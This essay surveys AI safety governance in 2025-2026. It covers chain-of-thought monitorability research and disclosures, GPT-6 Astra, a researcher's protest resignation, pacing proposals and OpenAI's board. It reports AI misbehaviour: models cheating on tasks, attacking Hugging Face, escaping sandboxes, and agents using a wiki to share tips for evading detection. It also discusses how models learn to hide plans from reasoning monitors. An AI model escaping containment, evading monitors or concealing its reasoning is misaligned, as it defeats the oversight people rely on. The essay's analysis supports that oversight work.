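A responsible scaling policy could, in principle, stop a company from training its next model. In July 2025 a group of researchers asked for much less. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to check how much people can learn from the reasoning that models write down, and to publish what they found. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others came from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. (The lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026.)

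### Why the reasoning is worth reading

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. The model can do only a limited number of computing steps in a row, called its depth, before it produces its next token. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back.

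Suppose a model can do 100 sequential steps between tokens, and a problem takes 10,000. The model then has to write about 100 tokens to solve it. If the model's depth doubles, it needs only about 50, and if its depth rises a hundredfold, it can solve the problem while writing almost nothing. Models learn to write from human text, so by default these tokens are in ordinary language, though nothing guarantees that people will understand them.

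Korbak and colleagues distinguished tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. Monitoring is much more reliable for the first kind, because in the second the model may do something harmful without leaving a trace in the text. They expected most of the worst harms to require long planning, but acknowledged that some dangerous actions would not.

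Models have sometimes stated their intent openly, writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. Investigators relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

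Readable text can still be hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Anthropic's investigation found that the model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators had to decide how seriously to take what it wrote.

### What could make it less informative

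Some ordinary training choices could make a model's reasoning harder to read or less revealing. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which does not specifically encourage reasoning in clear English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may be worse. If a company penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. Even training only the final answers to look good can affect the reasoning, because the same parameters usually produce both.

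A developer could also build a model that reasons at length in its internal numbers. People in the field call this latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese. Researchers had built small models of this kind by 2025.

The authors asked developers to create good tests of how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. They wrote that a small loss of readability could be justified if a new training method made a model much better aligned. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, since a company might then feel pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

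### Why this was easier to accept than a pause

This request named specific tests and the document in which to report them, so an engineer could start on it the next day. The pause letter was harder to act on because it used a limit that OpenAI's rivals could only guess at.

The request was also easy for companies to meet in 2025. The best models already reasoned in text because that worked, and no frontier laboratory was known to have an unreadable method that worked better and would have to be given up. Companies had their own uses for the text too, such as finding out why a model had failed a test or whether it had cheated. A pause would have delayed each laboratory's progress by months, with no comparable benefit to the company.

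Executives could also hardly dismiss the people making the request as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Unlike most signatories of the pause letter, many of the paper's authors worked on frontier models and would have to carry out the request themselves. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, both former OpenAI researchers by then, endorsed the paper, as did Geoffrey Hinton.

But like the one-sentence extinction statement, the request left every difficult decision to the company. A developer could measure a decline, publish it, consider it and still release the model. The request was specific and undemanding, so we can't tell from its success which quality mattered more.

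### Tests and disclosures

Companies soon began to build the tests. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind proposed scoring reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The scores could give early warning of unreadable reasoning, but they don't test for deliberate concealment or whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

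In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a broader set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In some, researchers change the prompt in a way that alters the model's behaviour, then check whether its reasoning reveals the influence. The main score in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, multiplies the share of relevant cases a monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor with rates of 90% and 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026 so other developers could use it, as described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

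By then the Frontier Model Forum, the big AI companies' own industry body, had recommended in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers create and publish such tests. This was a fairly clear industry endorsement of the request, though not a binding one.

To see what companies actually disclosed, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

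- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can read the reasoning
- how well it reflects what the model really computed
- how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss
- how much the reasoning adds to watching the model's actions alone

No company reported all five, but each appeared in at least one company's reports, which suggests that full reporting is feasible. Most of the results came from private tests, so outsiders couldn't repeat them or compare companies properly.

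Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. These disclosures are a good sign for the request, since the companies would probably have preferred better results.

### Accidental training on the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI also admitted that they had accidentally done something the paper had warned about. A technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the safety non-profit Redwood Research, lists this alongside a separate, smaller error with Opus 4.6 and an earlier lapse with Opus 4. Redwood argues that Anthropic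 should have changed its process after finding the smaller error, to prevent a repeat. That seems right, since the larger error had gone unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI found its own lapses after building a system to detect this kind of training and using it to check past runs. In some of the training, the grading models could see the reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

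These lapses suggest that even a company that agrees with the request may not follow it without automatic checks. They also show why disclosure is useful, since outsiders could not have discovered the errors by using the finished models.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that can't reshape its reasoning when told to probably can't disguise it either.

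Six months later that was much less true. When OpenAI tested chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, 60.9%, according to system-card figures quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*. Astra could also do much more without writing any reasoning.

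In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning when researchers told them to. It had seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Korbak, then at OpenAI, added that the monitors used in practice, which also see the model's actions, still worked reliably. But OpenAI had relied partly on Astra's written reasoning to conclude that the model was well aligned, as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out, and that evidence becomes weaker as the reasoning reveals less.

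OpenAI released the model. The company promised in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it didn't state the limit.

The architecture was more controversial. Days before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which passes text through some layers more than once. This saves computing power and lets a model do more before it has to write anything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who also co-wrote the paper, said that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several critics were relieved, but many still feared that other companies would copy the method and take it much further.

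Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a company using an architecture without monitorable reasoning should document the decision in its system card. Astra's reasoning was still largely monitorable, so the suggestion didn't strictly apply. But outsiders first heard about recurrent depth from a leak, and Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI still hadn't categorically confirmed the design. People would probably have panicked less if OpenAI had explained it first.

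### What the paper changed

OpenAI would probably have done much of this anyway. In a forum discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, one commenter recalled that many people at OpenAI had explicitly wanted, for the sake of safety, to avoid training on the reasoning. Pachocki said the company had worked to preserve this kind of monitoring since its first reasoning models. He and Bowen Baker, another of the paper's authors, also helped write OpenAI's tests, so the request was partly a public statement of what some of its recipients already planned to do.

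European rules could also explain some of the reporting. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send regulators a report on each model's evaluations and safeguards.

The best evidence that a developer gave something up to keep reasoning readable is OpenAI's statement that it limited Astra's recurrent depth for this purpose. If the statement is accurate, OpenAI lost some efficiency, but outsiders don't know how much, or whether the paper influenced the decision.

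The paper's clearer effect was to give critics a standard to hold companies to. Within days of the leak, TNW reminded readers that Pachocki had helped write the warning. That made the decline embarrassing for OpenAI, but the company still went ahead with the release.

### When a small request becomes a large one

An invented example shows why agreement may not last. Suppose readable reasoning is worth 3 units to a company, because it helps staff find faults, and another 10 to everyone else, because it makes accidents less likely. The company will reject an unreadable method worth 2 units to it, whether or not anyone asks. If the method is worth 5, the company does better by switching, although the world as a whole loses 8. The request changes the outcome only when the method is worth more than 3 to the company, and complying then leaves the company worse off.

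That gain seems to be growing. Recurrent depth makes models cheaper to run at a time when customers complain about prices. Ordinary progress may also make reasoning less informative. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models do more without written reasoning when their base models predict text better. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor in this way. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

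If they are right, avoiding unusual architectures won't be enough. A company might have to leave a better base model unused, or wait until it had another way to oversee it, which would be close to the pause that laboratories refused in 2023. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) makes the more modest request that every frontier laboratory do as OpenAI has done and publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as its base models improve.

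Some researchers doubt that readable reasoning deserves this much effort. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called it too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard and opposed making it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a useful method early just because it might fail one day, especially without a replacement. Shavit has the better argument about what to do now, but Achiam's warning is a good reason for a company not to base its whole safety case on readable reasoning.

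Advocates who want a firmer commitment disagree about its form. A company could promise to avoid certain architectures, or promise that its finished models will be monitorable enough by whatever method it likes. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* favours a rule on architecture because it is hard to persuade a company to give up a model it has already trained. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure that depth, which could make such a rule possible to check. But a limit on depth would not prevent the loss of monitorability that comes from better base models. A rule about results would cover that loss, but it would mean asking a company to shelve a finished product that fell short.

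OpenAI now wants the first safety check shared by all the leading laboratories to test monitorability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company has not proposed an exact threshold or said how a laboratory would pass.

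## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the 2026 promises to slow down

Most of the researchers who asked for readable reasoning stayed in their jobs, but Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and told the public why. He objected to capabilities research, which he had done himself. He had worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Four days after he resigned, leaders of four of the biggest laboratories publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Much of this was under way before he left, so his resignation can't explain all of it.

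### Earlier protest resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI said that people who left could keep their shares, and it released most former staff from the agreements. His sacrifice made the complaint hard to dismiss, but the changes did not affect what OpenAI built.

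Jan Leike, an author of the early RLHF work, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 with a similar warning. In the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reports about 6 million views for Leike's announcement and 1 million for Sharma's. Coxon's first post had 169 million within five days. The message had hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the difference.

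### The summer before he left

In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this convenient, since a company already bringing in billions of dollars would keep earning while its competitors stood still.

OpenAI's models then attacked Hugging Face. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems, and both paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on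 evading restrictions and detection.

OpenAI had also started to slow down. In August it said it would delay Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which a company tests a model. (Axios later dated a delay with much the same cause to September. There may have been two, or OpenAI may have announced the same one again.)

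Fist and Khan, in *should we pace ai self improvement*, report that more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier company signed an open letter before Coxon resigned. They urged the government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a much smaller request than asking an employer to slow down now.

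### What Coxon claimed

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". He warned that some of the people building this technology believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He said executives expressed this fear in private but used more sensible-sounding language with the press.

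Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon, who was leaving the industry altogether, made a more specific argument than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to overtake them if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

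Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development, which paddo says Sanders was already drafting. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell".

Critics questioned how much Coxon could know about Anthropic. He had written that he spent a total of three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's headline implied that he spent all three at Anthropic, although the article gets this right. paddo, relying on the Daily Caller, reports that he moved from OpenAI in July 2026. If so, he had worked at Anthropic for five and a half to ten weeks. That fits the six weeks some critics gave, but not the "four months" in paddo's own summary.

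Coxon's short stay makes his account of Anthropic's habits less reliable, but has much less effect on his account of OpenAI's. It doesn't affect his main argument, since anyone can see that the two companies are competing and that both have warned of catastrophe.

Critics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. He had clearly arranged the coverage in advance, which is normal for someone who wants to be heard and doesn't make his message less true. But a researcher who quits without a newspaper story ready should expect a much smaller audience.

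### When colleagues agree in public

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Sam Marks and Joe Benton, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki called for extreme caution, and two safety researchers said they personally thought the laboratories should slow down. But in its official statement, Anthropic praised its own safeguards.

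paddo thinks these replies explain the size of the audience, because nobody senior at either company had publicly agreed with earlier leavers. That is plausible, although the number of views can't settle it. The newspaper interview and a summer of alarming incidents would also have helped, and the posts had reached 100 million people very quickly.

Zvi Mowshowitz called what happened a preference cascade. People often hide an opinion when they think few others share it, or that their employer would punish them for stating it. Each person who speaks makes it a little safer for the next. Suppose ten colleagues all think their company is taking too much risk. One will say so regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for the other nine. Once the first person speaks, all ten eventually do. But if the first person also needs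 to hear someone else first, nobody speaks, even though all ten still think the company is taking too much risk.

Someone who has just resigned is well placed to speak out first because they have no job to lose. The example also shows why an outsider can badly misjudge opinion inside a company, and why that opinion can seem to change suddenly.

Still, these opinions were already fairly public by September. Hubinger had written about the danger for years, and 1,300 people had signed the letter. The public mainly learned how worried Hubinger was and that he saw no adequate plan. Only a few people replied, and colleagues who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain by contradicting him in front of 100 million readers. The visible agreement may have made the staff look more united than they were.

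### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet by turning its computers into a network that the agents controlled.

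He proposed three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Each frontier company | To start at once, whatever others did |
| **Democratic coordination** | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with help from governments | Nothing binding |
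| **Global coordination** | Agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can check them | Governments | Nothing binding |

Only one step bound Anthropic, and it wouldn't slow anything down by itself. Amodei presented it as a way to verify later promises. In the two-company example, evaluators who can see inside both companies raise *q*, each company's confidence that the other is going slow. That is useful preparation, but it postpones the decision about whether to hold back.

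For the global step, Amodei thought countries could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on a common standard for testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side enough to deter the other.

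He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. An extra year or two now, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research, but it doesn't fully answer the 2023 pause letter, which also called for time to write safety rules and set up regulators, work that didn't require stronger models.

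The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger but much less about the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary and that a company shouldn't make that decision. Amodei offered outside evaluators and asked governments for help with the rest, while continuing to build AI.

Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay, but he probably didn't cause it. Anthropic had favoured an option to slow down since June, and both of Amodei's reasons were about that summer's events. Four days is also a short time to write such a plan and commit a company to its first step. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, judged that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to the resignation but would have much the same effect.

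### Rivals agree, and critics object

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic a lot of computing capacity, wrote, "Dario is right." Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

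None of the three had to say how much slower. In this the agreement resembled the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, but it went further because OpenAI and Anthropic each promised a specific action that outsiders could check. Altman also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

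David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were free to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, makes a similar point, but adds that competition had driven much of the progress and that the White House didn't want to lose its lead over China. Trump had pushed back against the idea of slowing down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public. (OpenAI said it would wait until after 2026 while it worked on safety.)

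The companies can partly answer Sacks by pointing to competition law. Rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver for this reason. But competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, and Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver or new legislation before working on safety. Sacks's reply is therefore a fair test of how much each leader would give up without a guarantee from the others.

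Other critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market.

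A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down together, because its lead lasts longer. But Bostrom argued that a lead also gives a company time to make a dangerous system safe, so an honest leader and a cynical one would both have reason to ask for a joint slowdown. A better way to tell them apart is whether the company slows down before its rivals have to.

### Pacing without a speed

A promise to slow down is difficult to check when nobody has said by how much. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. He distinguished pacing, which means choosing how fast to go as conditions change, from a pause, which stops progress and later restarts it.

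In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a supporter who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. On that reading, a company could keep its promise without going any slower than it does today. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI systems above a stated level of capability appear in a given country or worldwide. Under that definition, outsiders could at least see whether a limit had worked.

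OpenAI had the same difficulty. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be harder still. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

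### Releases, capabilities and training plans

Companies released new models about as quickly as before. Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, two months after GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that the length AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year and would have grown by about 70% in the 12 weeks after Amodei's essay.

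The figures show no quick, visible slowdown after the September statements, but this doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. Training and testing take months, so many of the autumn's releases probably reflect decisions made before September. METR's trend is based on models that companies had already built, so it can't yet show the effect of anything they have since postponed. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast.

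Training plans are a better test because a company can change them immediately. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was willing to wait longer. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

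Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced both measures, also called for a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a much longer waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

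*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. The median estimate was that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

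The number is small because research continues during the delay. Researchers can use the chips for other work while they wait, and the run can then use six more weeks of improvements in method. At the speed METR measured, even a complete halt to progress for six weeks would only shorten the tasks models could handle at any later date by about 23%.

The 14-day rule has more effect if Anthropic keeps following it, because it applies to each new frontier model. Researchers would always be using AI help at least two weeks behind the best available. Lifland estimated that following the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are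 medians of very uncertain forecasts from a group that wants a pause, so the ranking of the measures is more reliable than the numbers.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and worries that a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks America should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Modest delays that keep the American lead are a sensible plan if Amodei is right that a year or two of extra alignment research would be enough. If Lifland is right, such delays mostly use up time that governments need for negotiating.

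Anthropic's delay is still unusual because a leading company gave up some of its lead before any rule required it to, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. But Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after selling its shares and 12 weeks after Coxon left, and gave reasons that don't depend on him. The delay also doesn't closely match what he asked for. OpenAI slowed its training because a model had escaped, and it did so before Coxon resigned, if Heath's date is right. The escapes seem to have changed training plans more than the resignation did.

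### Resign, stay or refuse

Coxon's success restarted an argument about what employees should do if they think their company is behaving dangerously. One proposal was that they stay, refuse to do capabilities work, and make the company decide whether to fire them. Its supporters thought this would embarrass executives more than a resignation. If the company fired them, the remaining staff would see colleagues punished for following their conscience, and if it kept them, it couldn't replace them with people who had fewer scruples. Employees who refuse also risk their jobs every day, which is strong evidence that they are sincere.

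The most common reply was that the company wouldn't fire anyone. It could give a respected objector something harmless to do, leave him out of decisions, and wait until he made a mistake that justified dismissing him. Someone who resigns can choose when to leave and prepare a newspaper interview.

It is also much easier to tell whether someone has left than whether someone inside is refusing harmful work, especially when the company calls nearly everything safety research. The history of RLHF shows that even the people doing the work can find it hard to tell safety research from harmful work. Some advocates added that working among people who believe in the company gradually changes your judgement, and that every respected person who stays makes the company look more respectable.

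One researcher who had joined OpenAI intending never to work on capabilities said this had been possible because of an easy-going manager, an established reputation and a different company culture. A new employee without those advantages would find it harder. Nobody in the debate had good examples from tobacco, leaded petrol or another harmful industry that compared refusing the work with resigning.

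Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy suggests that employees have some power. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Still, if companies change their practices to attract staff, they should also worry about staff leaving.

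Whether a researcher should resign or stay probably depends on the job. A pretraining researcher who stays and does the work helps make models more capable, even if he voices concerns to colleagues, so he needs a very good reason to stay. An alignment researcher may be doing useful work that nobody outside the company could do. Coxon's resignation drew attention to the danger, which people who had stayed then confirmed. Hubinger's reply carried weight because he still worked at Anthropic and was describing his own field.

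The next person to resign may not reach as many readers as Coxon did. Leike and Sharma gave much the same warning to a small fraction of his audience, and reporters will lose interest if resignations become routine. Refusing as a group might work better than leaving or refusing alone. If a tenth of the people who signed the employees' letter turned down the same project on the same day, the companies would have to find harmless work for 130 researchers.

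## OpenAI's board, outside evaluators and dismissed safety staff

OpenAI's employees have shown how much influence they can have by threatening to leave together. On a Friday in November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, using the kind of power that safety advocates had hoped would keep the company to its promises. The following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might quit unless he was reinstated, and within two days they got most of what they wanted, including his return.

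Safety advocates had gained a seat on OpenAI's board through a grant. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) promised OpenAI $30 million, and as part of the agreement its head, Holden Karnofsky, became an OpenAI director. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

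On paper, the board was very powerful. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later opened a for-profit subsidiary under Altman, but the non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. Microsoft had invested billions but, according to the technology site Silicon UK, had no direct say in governance. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

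On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Toner gave examples in an interview six months later, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

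By then it was too late to persuade the staff. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever signed the employees' letter himself. Altman returned after five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat.

Nobody had seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But the directors controlled only who ran the company. They couldn't make anyone work there, and they depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been true in principle, but most of the staff would have moved to Microsoft and continued their work there without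 a non-profit board overseeing it.

The directors also asked people to trust an accusation against a successful leader without seeing evidence, when employees stood to gain a lot of money by backing him. Publishing the examples immediately might not have saved the board, but it would have given sympathetic employees a case to defend.

The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce safety. A law firm that later reviewed the decision concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, and had done so because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. Still, a board needs accurate information to oversee safety, and any board that tried to stop a profitable project would face the same pressure from staff and investors.

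### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after a year of review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, because it can appoint and replace all its directors. The Foundation also owns shares in the business. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, puts the stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

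The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole organisation. Under the agreement with California, it can require safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plans, thinks the most important concession was the requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

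The attorneys general also kept some power. According to 80,000 Hours, they can meet the foundation's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

This arrangement looks better than the one in 2023. Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to resign over it. The directors would also have the backing of a written agreement with two states.

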